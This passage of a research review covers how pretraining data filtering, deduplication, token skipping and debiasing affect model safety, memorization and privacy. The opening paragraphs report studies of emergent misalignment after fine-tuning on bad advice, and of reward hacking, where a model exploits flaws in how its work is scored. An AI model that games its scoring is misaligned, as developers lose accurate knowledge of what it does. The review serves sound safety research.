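The gains from good examples lasted through further training on ordinary code and multiple-choice questions, but they didn't protect against harmful training. When the researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar limit for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work. Synthetic documents taught the model that such cheating was compatible with good behavior, but cheating still led to broader misalignment.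 Prompts during training that presented the cheating as acceptable did prevent this broader misalignment.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Filters that remove whole documents also discard harmless text. A medical filter could delete an entire article about growing vegetables in water because one sentence mentions salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to judge each token in context, so that it could distinguish a virus in a patient from one in a computer. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

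They tried two ways of filtering the tokens that the classifier marked as medical. In loss masking, the model still reads those tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. In the largest models, token removal reduced performance on medical text to the level of an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering reduced it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth.

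Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions normally. On new medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. In this case, whether filtering helped or hindered later safety training depended on the filtering method.

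Removing tokens made refusal training work better, which seems to contradict the findings on toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model solved an easier problem. To refuse medical questions, it only had to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. Toxic text can't be separated this way because it largely consists of ordinary words that also appear in harmless sentences.

This shortcut allows only coarse control. In the filtered models, linear probes could separate medical text from other text almost as well as in the unfiltered ones, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. If a filter had removed two areas of medicine, a developer would have difficulty getting the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

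### What the later training needs

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the effect of filtering depends on whether it targets knowledge or a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a small fraction of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work out the fact. Insulting someone requires no special knowledge, so a model can still do it after filtering, and the filtering may leave safety training with a poorer representation of insults to work with.

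This distinction fits most of the evidence, but it is too simple to be a rule. Filtering text about AI reduced misaligned behavior, which is a propensity, and some of that benefit survived post-training. Training on examples of good AI behavior worked much better than filtering, perhaps because many of the examples described an AI considering a misaligned action and deciding against it. A model trained only on filtered data would have seen few examples of an AI either taking such an action or rejecting it.

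Knowledge can also be hard to remove if a model can infer it from facts that it needs. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with invented medicines and a model of 135 million parameters. A patient might ask whether a medicine has a dangerous side effect, but someone who wants to hurt a person might ask which medicine causes that effect. The researchers removed all text that answered the second kind of question and left the safety information. Attacks still obtained harmful answers 31% of the time, or 43% after further training on harmless data. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

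In that experiment, it worked better to keep the safety information and add a short label after each passage marking it as safe or unsafe. Combined with the original filter, this reduced the two attack rates to 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions. Fine-tuning also used the labels, so the result shows the value of designing the two stages together, and pretraining alone can't explain it.

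Image generators have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models could produce unsafe images even when a filter had removed all the unsafe images it found, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Later fine-tuning on only safe images increased the rate of unsafe output for every version of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on harmless data didn't restore the biology knowledge that filtering had removed. The effect of a filter is therefore more likely to last when the model can't assemble the unwanted ability from the remaining data.

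Developers can also keep harmful examples in the data but change them so that the model learns to recognize them, not imitate them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes turning the most harmful pretraining text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.

The choice is harder when one document contains both dangerous knowledge and a behavior the model should learn to recognize. An extremist manual, for instance, might combine technical instructions with hateful language. Deleting the manual would remove both, and keeping it with a warning label could still teach the model the instructions. Token-level filtering could remove only the instructions and leave the hateful passages for labeling, but none of these studies tested that combination.

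## Does shrinking a dataset raise memorization of what remains?

Filtering and deduplication shrink a dataset, but developers don't always shorten training to match. When they don't, the model makes more passes over the remaining text, which can offset some of the reduction in memorization from deduplication. Removing personal records can also lead a model to reveal other people's records, even when the number of passes stays the same.

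### How a smaller dataset adds passes

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on T tokens and has a dataset of N tokens. The number of passes is

passes = T / N

If a filter removes half of the dataset and T stays fixed, the number of passes over the remaining data doubles. Exposure is copies × loss weight × passes, so the exposure of every remaining text doubles too.

Deduplication also cuts the number of copies, so its effect on a text depends on how many copies the text had. The table assumes the model would have made one pass over the original data, that every weight is 1, and that each step removes half the tokens.

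| Copies in the original data | Exposure, original data | Exposure after filtering, if all copies survive | Exposure after deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 |

If deduplication halves a dataset and the model still trains on the same number of tokens, exposure falls only for texts that had more than two copies. In general, the break-even number of copies is the old size of the dataset divided by the new size. Deduplication therefore moves exposure from repeated texts to unique ones. This usually helps, because models rarely reproduce passages with low exposure. A filter that ignores repetition raises the exposure of everything it keeps, including the repeated texts.

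### The deduplicated Pythia models

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared how much the original and deduplicated Pythia models memorized. The deduplicated models trained on about 300 billion tokens, or about 1.5 passes over their smaller dataset.

Biderman and colleagues gave each model 32 tokens from the start of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. The original 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62% of sequences. The deduplicated models memorized only slightly less. The researchers suggest that the additional half pass may have offset the benefit of deduplication.

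They didn't test that explanation, and it is probably incomplete. In experiments by Kandpal and colleagues, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often models generated a training passage. At that rate, 1.5 passes instead of one would nearly double how often this happens, but for most texts it starts from a very low level. Near-duplicates that survived deduplication could explain part of the result, as could text that is easy to predict, such as standard legal notices.

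The researchers' counting method may also have overstated the effect of deduplication. They scored each model on its own training data, where a memorized passage with 100 copies can count many times. Removing the extra copies would lower the score even if the model still memorized the passage.

Pythia's saved checkpoints would allow a better test. The deduplicated models finished their first pass through the data about two thirds of the way through training, so researchers could track the same passages from then until the end. They would need the large models, because small ones miss much of what large ones memorize. The 1.4-billion-parameter model memorized only 55% of the sequences that the original 12-billion-parameter model memorized.

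### Why developers repeat filtered data

Repeating good data can produce a better model than using more data of lower quality. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web text, with DCLM-baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier ranks highest. With the same number of training tokens, ten passes over DCLM-baseline gave better average results on 22 tasks than one pass over RefinedWeb. This held for training runs of very different sizes.

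The result depended on raising the weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting by pulling a model's parameters toward zero during training. The table gives average scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline.

| Passes over the data | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
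| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Fresh text of the same quality was still better than repeated text, but doubling the weight decay undid more than half of the harm from ten passes. Repetition also worked less well when the researchers made the model larger without training it on more tokens.

Fang and colleagues measured only performance, not memorization. In their comparison, every document that passed the filter had ten times its original exposure. If each doubling of the passes triples the rate at which a model generates a passage, ten passes would raise that rate nearly 40-fold. This is a rough extrapolation from older models, and higher weight decay might reduce the effect, but developers still have a reason to test for copying before they adopt the recipe.

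Repetition eventually makes the model worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on the same 75 million tokens for 100 passes. Its loss on held-out text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones delayed the lowest point to the 28th pass and reduced the loss at that point from 4.015 to 3.841. But the model still had to predict every original token, so this noise might not stop it from learning to recite a text.

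### The same text in a larger dataset

*Hubble*, the suite of models whose developers inserted chosen texts into the training data, shows how dataset size affects memorization. Its eight main models cover every combination of two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and data with or without the inserted texts. The developers assigned texts at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. The inserted copies totaled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller dataset.

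For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted texts less on nearly every test. The larger models memorized texts after fewer copies than the smaller ones did.

The exposure formula doesn't predict the effect of dataset size. Each model made a single pass over its data, so a text with 16 copies had an exposure of 16 in both datasets. But the text made up a larger share of training in the smaller dataset, where it appeared on average once every 6 billion tokens, compared with once every 31 billion in the larger one. A developer who shrinks a dataset and also shortens training to avoid extra passes may therefore still see more memorization of what remains. The experiment can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of training length, because the models with more data also trained for five times as long.

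Memorization also depends on when in training a text appears. Models with 1 billion parameters forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but they memorized texts that appeared only in the last quarter more than texts spread throughout. *Hubble* therefore recommends placing sensitive data early. Extra passes over the dataset would undermine that advice, since a model trained for ten passes sees every text again in the last tenth of training.

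### Removing records can expose others

A developer might try to protect privacy by finding the records that a model leaks most and deleting them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 labeled pictures. They trained 200,000 models and used LiRA, the membership inference attack based on reference models, to measure how easy each picture was to identify as training data. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and trained new models on the rest.

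The researchers set the attack to wrongly flag only 0.01% of pictures that weren't in the training data. In the original models, it identified 1.5% of all the training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain after the most exposed were deleted. The deletion should therefore have made the attack 15 times less successful. But in new models trained without the deleted pictures, the attack identified 0.6% of the same 45,000, so the deletion had made some of the remaining pictures easier to identify.

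Removing 5,000 random pictures instead hardly changed the attack's success, so having less data doesn't explain the effect. The model also hadn't simply used freed-up capacity to memorize other pictures, because replacing the deleted pictures with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labeled ones did not restore the protection.

The most likely explanation is that similar unusual pictures make each other's presence in the training data harder to detect. If a dataset has two odd photographs of similar boats, a model can learn something about each from the other. Once one is removed, the model has to rely on the remaining photograph to classify such boats, which makes that photograph's presence easier to detect. For ten pictures that became much more exposed after 5,000 others were removed, removing only the 25 most influential training pictures for each caused more than half of the same increase in exposure.

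Duplicates had a similar effect. Carlini and colleagues found five pictures whose exposure rose especially sharply after deduplication, and removing one or two duplicates of each explained the whole increase. The experiment could leave out a picture while keeping its duplicate, so the attack had trouble telling which of the two the model had trained on. Keeping duplicates still doesn't protect the privacy of a person whose photograph appears twice, because either copy reveals that the person was in the data.

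Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, 2025). They took email addresses from the public emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and inserted each one once into Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on this text, then gave it 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages. An address counted as extracted if the model produced it in response to any prompt.

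The researchers deleted every extracted address, fine-tuned the original GPT-2-XL again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The new model no longer output the deleted addresses, but it output some that the first model hadn't. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the prompts produced no further addresses. The newly extracted addresses had already been easier for the first model to predict than the ones that no model output, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

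Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance variation between training runs, the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than these five did. Extra passes over the remaining data can't explain the effect either, because an email address is only a few tokens long and deleting some of them barely shrinks the dataset.

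The two studies disagree about random deletion, which had almost no effect on the image classifiers. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. The image study measured how often an attack succeeded across tens of thousands of pictures, an average that can stay the same even if a few people become more exposed. The language-model study looked for particular addresses that became extractable.

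### Adding similar records can expose them too

Despite these results, a second experiment by Borkar and colleagues suggests that developers should not leave personal data in their datasets. They made ten datasets containing 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the email addresses, each including all the addresses in the smaller ones. They trained a model on each dataset for three passes, then generated text by sampling each token from the 40 most likely instead of always taking the top one.

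The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. The number revealed rose about fivefold, though there were only twice as many addresses to find. Adding new addresses also exposed more of those already in the data. Extraction of the addresses in the smallest dataset rose by a factor of up to about 7.5. In 41 of the 45 pairs of models, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the addresses that both were trained on.

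Similar names appear to be a large part of the reason. In separate runs, the researchers saved models at regular intervals and found 177 cases in which an address became extractable some time after the model had trained on it. They returned to the previous saved model, removed text that contained the names in those addresses, and trained again. Only 10 of the addresses were extractable after that. Many addresses follow the same pattern of first name, last name and company, so training on one can strengthen the model's memory of another.

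The experiment with ten datasets, read in reverse, implies that removing half of the addresses would make the rest safer on average. This is compatible with the results on deletion, because a removal can lower the total number of addresses a model reveals while exposing some that were previously safe. It is therefore worth repeating the privacy test on all the remaining records after a removal, since checking only that the deleted ones are gone would miss anyone newly exposed.

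Both experiments involved fine-tuning on a small dataset full of similar addresses. *Hubble* offers some reassurance about pretraining on less similar data. It trained three models, each with only one type of inserted text in its training data, related to copyright, privacy or test questions. Memorization of each type was about the same as in the model that had all three.

### Skipping tokens so that repetition does less harm

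If a developer needs to make many passes, another option is to change what the model learns from each one. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed the Goldfish loss, which in effect gives some tokens in every text a loss weight of zero. The model still reads those tokens, but it never trains to predict them:

loss = −(1 / number of tokens kept) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

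Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 otherwise. To reproduce a long passage, the model has to guess every skipped token correctly, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the passage.

Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999. It would reproduce a 256-token passage perfectly 77% of the time. If the model had never trained on a third of the tokens and gave each of those a probability of 0.95, it would reproduce the passage perfectly only about 1% of the time.

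The Goldfish loss has to skip the same tokens on every pass. If it skipped a random quarter each time, the chance of skipping a given token on all of the first ten passes would be 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, and the model would eventually learn the whole text. Instead, it computes a number from the 13 tokens before each position and skips the token if that number is below a cut-off, so the same passage has the same gaps wherever it appears. The protection should also survive upweighting, because multiplying a skipped token's weight of zero still gives zero.

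To test the method under extreme repetition, the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, and none with a quarter of the tokens skipped. In a more realistic test, they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, which included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With a quarter or a third of the tokens skipped, it could continue those passages only about as well as a model that had never seen them.

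Because the method skips a quarter of the tokens, the model needed about 26.7 billion tokens of text to learn as much as an ordinary model did from 20 billion. The method offers much less protection against membership inference. The researchers used an attack that compares the model's loss on a text with how far the text can be compressed. It still identified well over 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of others.

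The Goldfish loss also can't remove what a model already knows. *Democratizing AI*, a 2025 report on training very large models, describes further training on Wikipedia pages with half of the tokens skipped. Copying fell to about the level seen for pages left out of that further training, but it rose slightly in the model with 405 billion parameters, probably because that model had already memorized some of the skipped tokens during pretraining.

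### What happened in Apertus

In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using the Goldfish loss throughout pretraining. They left only 2% of the tokens out of the loss, choosing them based on the 50 tokens before each position.

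The developers inserted passages from public-domain books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. They scored the match with Rouge-L, the share of the original's tokens that appear in the output in the same order, though not necessarily consecutively. The larger model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times, so it showed essentially no verbatim memorization on average.

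No version of Apertus was trained with the ordinary loss, so this result alone doesn't show how much skipping tokens helped. Even 128 copies are a tiny share of 15 trillion tokens, and *Hubble*'s results suggest that dilution reduces memorization by itself. The developers also stopped inserting the passages after 12 trillion tokens, so the model had plenty of time to forget them. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) provides better evidence by comparing 8-billion-parameter models trained with and without the Goldfish loss. After 128 exposures, the ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

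Apertus had a few failures that the averages don't show. Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution, which also appear many times elsewhere in the training data. The web versions often had different line breaks or tokenization from the inserted versions. Changing one token can alter which of the next 50 tokens the model skips, so the model could learn from one version what it had skipped in another.

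Even two versions remove most of the protection. Skipping 2% of tokens leaves out about 10 in a 500-token passage. If a second version skips tokens independently at the same rate, the expected number skipped in both is 500 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.2, so most such pairs would have no skipped tokens in common.

Using fewer preceding tokens would limit the damage from each difference between copies. With the 13 tokens that Hans and colleagues used, the skipped tokens line up again soon after a changed word. But if the number is too small, the model may never learn to finish some common phrases. Hans and colleagues also recommend standardizing details such as unusual spaces and hyphens before choosing which tokens to skip. Standardizing line breaks too might have prevented some of the failures in Apertus. Standardizing wouldn't help with copies whose wording differs every few words, which deduplication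 is also most likely to miss.

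## Does the order or number of mitigations change the result?

Some debiasing methods deliberately create near-copies of texts, which can raise memorization, and a deduplication program that runs afterwards would probably delete many of them. This prediction is based on the settings of a real pipeline, but no published experiment appears to have tested it. In tests on finished language models, whether a change survived could depend on the order in which changes were made. Evidence on the number of mitigations comes mainly from small classifiers. Adding more mitigations made these classifiers fairer on average but less accurate, and correcting one bias sometimes strengthened another.

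### Why deduplication can undo augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of a text with the gendered words swapped. If the original contains "the nurse said he was late", the copy contains "the nurse said she was late", so the pair does not teach a model to link nurses with either gender. The two texts are otherwise identical, and near-duplicate removal is designed to find such pairs.

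A 200-word text has 196 overlapping five-word sequences. If it contains two gendered words that are far apart, swapping the gender of each changes five sequences, or 10 in all. The original and the copy then share 186 of the 206 distinct sequences they contain between them, an overlap of about 0.90.

With the MinHash settings that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2, the program counts two texts as near-duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one of 14 buckets. Each fingerprint matches with a probability equal to the overlap, so the chance of flagging the swapped pair is

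1 − (1 − 0.90⁸)¹⁴ > 99.9%

The program would therefore almost certainly keep only one of the two texts. More swaps make a match less likely.

| Swapped words in a 200-word text | Sequences changed | Overlap | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 25 | 0.77 | about 85% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.59 | about 20% |

A biography with many pronouns would often keep both its original and swapped versions, while a text that mentions a person only once or twice would nearly always lose one of them.

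The effect on bias depends on which version the program keeps. Suppose a dataset has 900 texts about male engineers and 100 about female engineers, and augmentation brings both totals to 1,000. If the program always keeps the original, the totals return to 900 and 100, which undoes the debiasing. If it keeps one of each pair at random, about 500 of each remain, so the dataset stays balanced. A rule that prefers longer or higher-scoring texts could produce either result, or something in between.

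Deduplicating before augmentation avoids the problem, as long as nobody deduplicates again later. Reflection AI designed its deduplication to run regularly as new data arrives and applies it across its whole training mixture. One program in *CuratorKIT* stores the embeddings of texts it accepted in earlier runs, so it could reject a swapped copy that a developer adds months after the original.

A more precise comparison wouldn't necessarily help either. Reflection AI follows MinHash with a check that counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Two texts of 200 words with two substitutions between them differ by about 1%, so this check would confirm that they are near-duplicates. A developer could instead mark swapped copies and exclude them from matching, or run the program on the originals alone and give each copy the same result as its original.

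A sudden rise in the share of removed texts would be a useful warning. Lee and colleagues identified only about 3% of the texts in C4 as near-duplicates, so adding swapped copies of even a tenth of the dataset should noticeably raise that share. The copies would be harder to notice from cluster sizes, because most near-duplicate clusters in C4 were already pairs.

Keeping both versions can make training texts easier to identify, because the model trains twice on everything except the swapped words. When Matzken and colleagues added swapped passages to GPT-2's fine-tuning data, an attack identified slightly more of the training texts.

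### Should deduplication come before or after filtering?

Deduplicating web text takes a lot of computing power, so developers typically leave it until last, when less text remains. Penedo and colleagues did it before quality filtering because they planned to test many filters. They could then see how each filter would affect the final dataset, because no later step could change the result.

Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026), in *AQL-Lite*, chose the opposite order for a dataset of Arabic web text and deduplicated last. Cleaning and simple quality rules reduced 885 billion tokens to 325 billion, and removing dialects left 275 billion. Quality and safety scoring followed by deduplication left 215 billion. This order let the deduplication program compare text without menus and cookie banners, and use the quality scores to help decide which copy to keep.

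The order can change which articles survive. Suppose ten websites carry the same article with different advertisements around it, and each page has an independent 30% chance of passing a quality filter. If the developer deduplicates first and keeps a random page, the article has a 30% chance of passing the filter. If the developer filters first, the chance that at least one page passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

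If the article is harmful, those extra chances make it more likely to stay in the training data. If a safety filter has a 10% chance of missing each page, the article gets through 10% of the time when deduplication comes first and 65% when filtering comes first. These figures assume the filter's errors on the ten pages are independent. In practice, a filter would usually treat similar pages alike, so the difference would be smaller, and for exact copies there would be none.

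Order also affects what a developer can learn from the duplicates. FineWeb2's rehydration, for example, relies on how many copies each document had before quality filtering. A program that runs after filtering can count only the copies that passed.

Neither project published a comparison of the two orders. Penedo and colleagues added steps in a fixed sequence and found that each step improved average benchmark scores. Boukhalfa and colleagues found that a model trained further on their curated data scored 3.51 points higher on four Arabic benchmarks than one trained on the same amount of raw web text. These results support the pipelines as a whole, but they don't show that the chosen order was better. Neither result concerns bias or copying.

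### How deduplication can weaken a filter

Fang and colleagues found that deduplicating data after quality filtering can lower the filter's precision, the share of what it keeps that is actually good. The filtered dataset they studied, DCLM-baseline, still contained many duplicates because its makers had deduplicated it in separate pieces. Removing these duplicates lowers precision because the filter had favored documents that were partly duplicated elsewhere.

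Suppose a filter's output contains nine copies each of ten good documents and one copy each of ten poor ones. Good documents make up 90 of the 100 texts. After deduplication, they make up only 10 of 20, although the filter's decisions haven't changed.

To measure the effect, Fang and colleagues used several methods to choose 138 billion tokens from the dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

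| Method of selection | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Choose documents at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Deduplicate, then choose at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Keep one copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of the documents that rank best on quality and duplicate count | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Choose whole groups of duplicates at random | 34.1 | 25.1 |

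The random selection was under 4% of the full dataset, so it contained few repeated documents. But a document with many copies was more likely to be selected, and deduplicating first removed that bias. The difference between the first two rows therefore comes mostly from which documents the model trained on. The last row shows that repetition in the training data did much more damage.

Deduplication did no harm when the researchers then selected documents by quality. The best-scoring method in the table uses one copy of each document and ranks documents by the worse of their quality rank and their duplicate-count rank.

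The large drop on MMLU may partly reflect how close the smaller models' scores were to chance. With 12-billion-parameter models and a different deduplication program, the score fell only from 58.3 to 56.8. After one pass over the data, deduplication lowered the average score on the 22 tasks from 55.0 to 53.3, but after ten passes it raised the average from 49.0 to 49.5. Fang and colleagues suggest that deduplication may become more important when developers repeat data many times.

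A small pilot could miss these effects. Near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many web files. A developer who tested the order of steps on the smaller version would have far fewer duplicates to remove than on the larger one.

All these scores measure ability, but the same reasoning applies to a filter for harmful text. If the harmful pages that the filter misses tend to have fewer copies than the harmless ones, deduplicating afterwards will increase the harmful pages' share of the dataset.

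### How order affects changes to finished models

The most systematic tests of order involve changes to finished models rather than to training data. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of knowledge editing, unlearning and compression methods, mainly on Llama-3 8B, an open language model. Knowledge editing corrects individual facts, unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge, and compression makes a model cheaper to run by deleting some of its weights or storing them less precisely.

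They applied each pair in both orders and defined two measures. With scores from 0 to 1, and for fixed settings, these are

order-free error = 1 − the better of the two scores

order sensitivity = the difference between the two scores

The paper's formula for the first measure takes the worse score, but the text describes taking the better one, and the reported results match the text. A pair works well together if both measures are low. The table gives results for how often the model produced the corrected fact, and its last column follows from the other two.

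| Editing method | Combined with | Order-free error | Order sensitivity | Scores in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AWQ compression | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ compression | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.79 and 0.43 |
| LoRA | RMU unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| LoRA | Gradient ascent unlearning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.00 |

AWQ and GPTQ both store weights less precisely, but GPTQ damaged the edits much more. Edits made with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, survived completely when combined with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of a dangerous topic. When combined with gradient ascent, which trains a model to give unwanted text a lower probability, they survived completely in one order and not at all in the other. They probably survived only when made after gradient ascent, because it also damaged the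 model's other knowledge.

No single order was best. Editing worked better before quantization with GPTQ but after quantization with AWQ, and usually after deleting weights. Unlearning generally worked better before compression. Compression conflicted most consistently with the other methods, weakening earlier edits and making later unlearning harder. Combining editing with the unlearning method RMU caused few problems.

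Many of these conflicts did not show up in tests of general ability. For one pair of editing and compression methods, changing the order made no measurable difference on MMLU but changed the edits' success rate by 24 percentage points. Developers of a data pipeline could also miss a conflict if they measure only benchmark scores.

The two measures can't always distinguish a conflict from a weak method. Gradient ascent was a poor unlearning method on its own, so a high error after combining it with another step doesn't prove that the other step interfered. The numbers also don't apply to training data, where an early step changes what the model learns. But developers could still measure order sensitivity for data steps. In the augmentation example, it would be the difference in a model's bias score between augmenting first and deduplicating first.

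### Do more mitigations make a model fairer?

In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested whether adding more fairness methods keeps reducing bias. They used logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on four datasets about income, credit, criminal defendants and a bank's marketing. Two of their nine methods change the data, four change the training and three change the finished model's predictions. Using at most one method from each stage, they made 50 combinations of two or three methods. They also tested each method alone and a model with no mitigation, and scored all 60 versions on nine measures of fairness.

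More methods helped on average. The share of group-fairness scores with a gap of less than one percentage point between groups rose from 2% with no mitigation to 12% with three. But the benefit of each extra method was uncertain. When results were averaged by number of methods, one method beat two in 16 of 36 comparisons (44%), which covered nine measures on four datasets. With so few comparisons, two methods' apparent advantage could easily be chance. Two and three methods did equally well.

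Applying three mitigations together gave worse accuracy or F1 than applying two in six of eight comparisons. (F1 combines the share of people a model marks as positive who really are positive with the share of real positives it finds.) Going from no mitigation to three lowered the average F1 score from 69% to 61% for the privileged group and from 63% to 49% for the unprivileged group. The gap between the groups doubled from 6 to 12 points, although the models became fairer on many other measures.

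Part of the explanation is that the gap between two groups can narrow because the model gets worse for at least one of them. On the income data, 13 versions narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the model wrongly predicted a low income. In 10 of them, that error became more common for men, women or both.

The choice of methods could matter more than their number. In tests by Ghai and colleagues, one combination of three methods ranked among the ten best on accuracy and fairness measures more often than any other. When the classifier was unsure, the last step in this combination gave unprivileged people the favorable outcome and privileged people the unfavorable one. Replacing that step with one that adjusts predictions to equalize error rates produced the combination that ranked among the ten worst most often. Some combinations were less fair than no mitigation on at least one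 measure.

The averages for one, two and three methods don't show the effect of number alone, because they cover different mixes of methods. Every combination of three changes the data, while only two of the nine single methods do. Ghai and colleagues also left every method at its default settings. A developer who weakened each method to suit the others might lose less accuracy.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

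Adding or choosing mitigations is harder when a dataset has several misleading patterns. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of car, such as an alley behind a city car. Independently, 95% have a matching object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

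One method they tested, a data mitigation, deletes images until the chosen groups are equal in size. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the background, the object or both didn't match the car. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Training data | Accuracy on the usual mix of images | Loss, mismatched background | Loss, mismatched object | Loss, both mismatched |
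|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing by object removed the model's reliance on objects but made its reliance on backgrounds about four times as strong. This happened because the object no longer helped predict the kind of car after balancing, but the background still matched it in 95% of the remaining images.

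Balancing both patterns solved the problem, but it removed 99% of the dataset, and accuracy fell to 71%. Only one image in 400 has both a mismatched background and a mismatched object, and balancing cuts the other three combinations to that same number. Balancing by one pattern keeps 10% of the dataset. The smaller dataset probably explains much of the fall in accuracy.

Methods that find misleading patterns automatically had a similar problem. Learning from Failure, which trains a debiased network on what a biased one gets wrong, reduced the loss from mismatched backgrounds to 11.6 points but raised the loss from mismatched objects to 18.4. Li and colleagues traced this to timing, because an ordinary network relied mainly on the background after one pass over the data and more on the object after two. Another method gives more weight to examples that an early version of the network gets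 wrong. It reduced reliance on backgrounds but increased reliance on objects if that version had trained for one pass, and did the reverse if it had trained for two.

The problem also occurred with natural photographs. In ImageNet, many pictures of cardboard cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and models learn to associate the watermark with cartons. Training on images with altered textures made a model less dependent on texture but more dependent on the watermark.

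*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes a simplified classifier mathematically. Each feature has a strength, and the classifier is right if the features that point to the correct answer have a greater total strength than those that point to the wrong one. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 1.5, and the background and object each have a strength of 2.

| Features the model still uses | Mismatched background only | Both mismatched |
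|---|---|---|
| Car, background and object | 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 1.5 (right) | 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −2.5 (wrong) |
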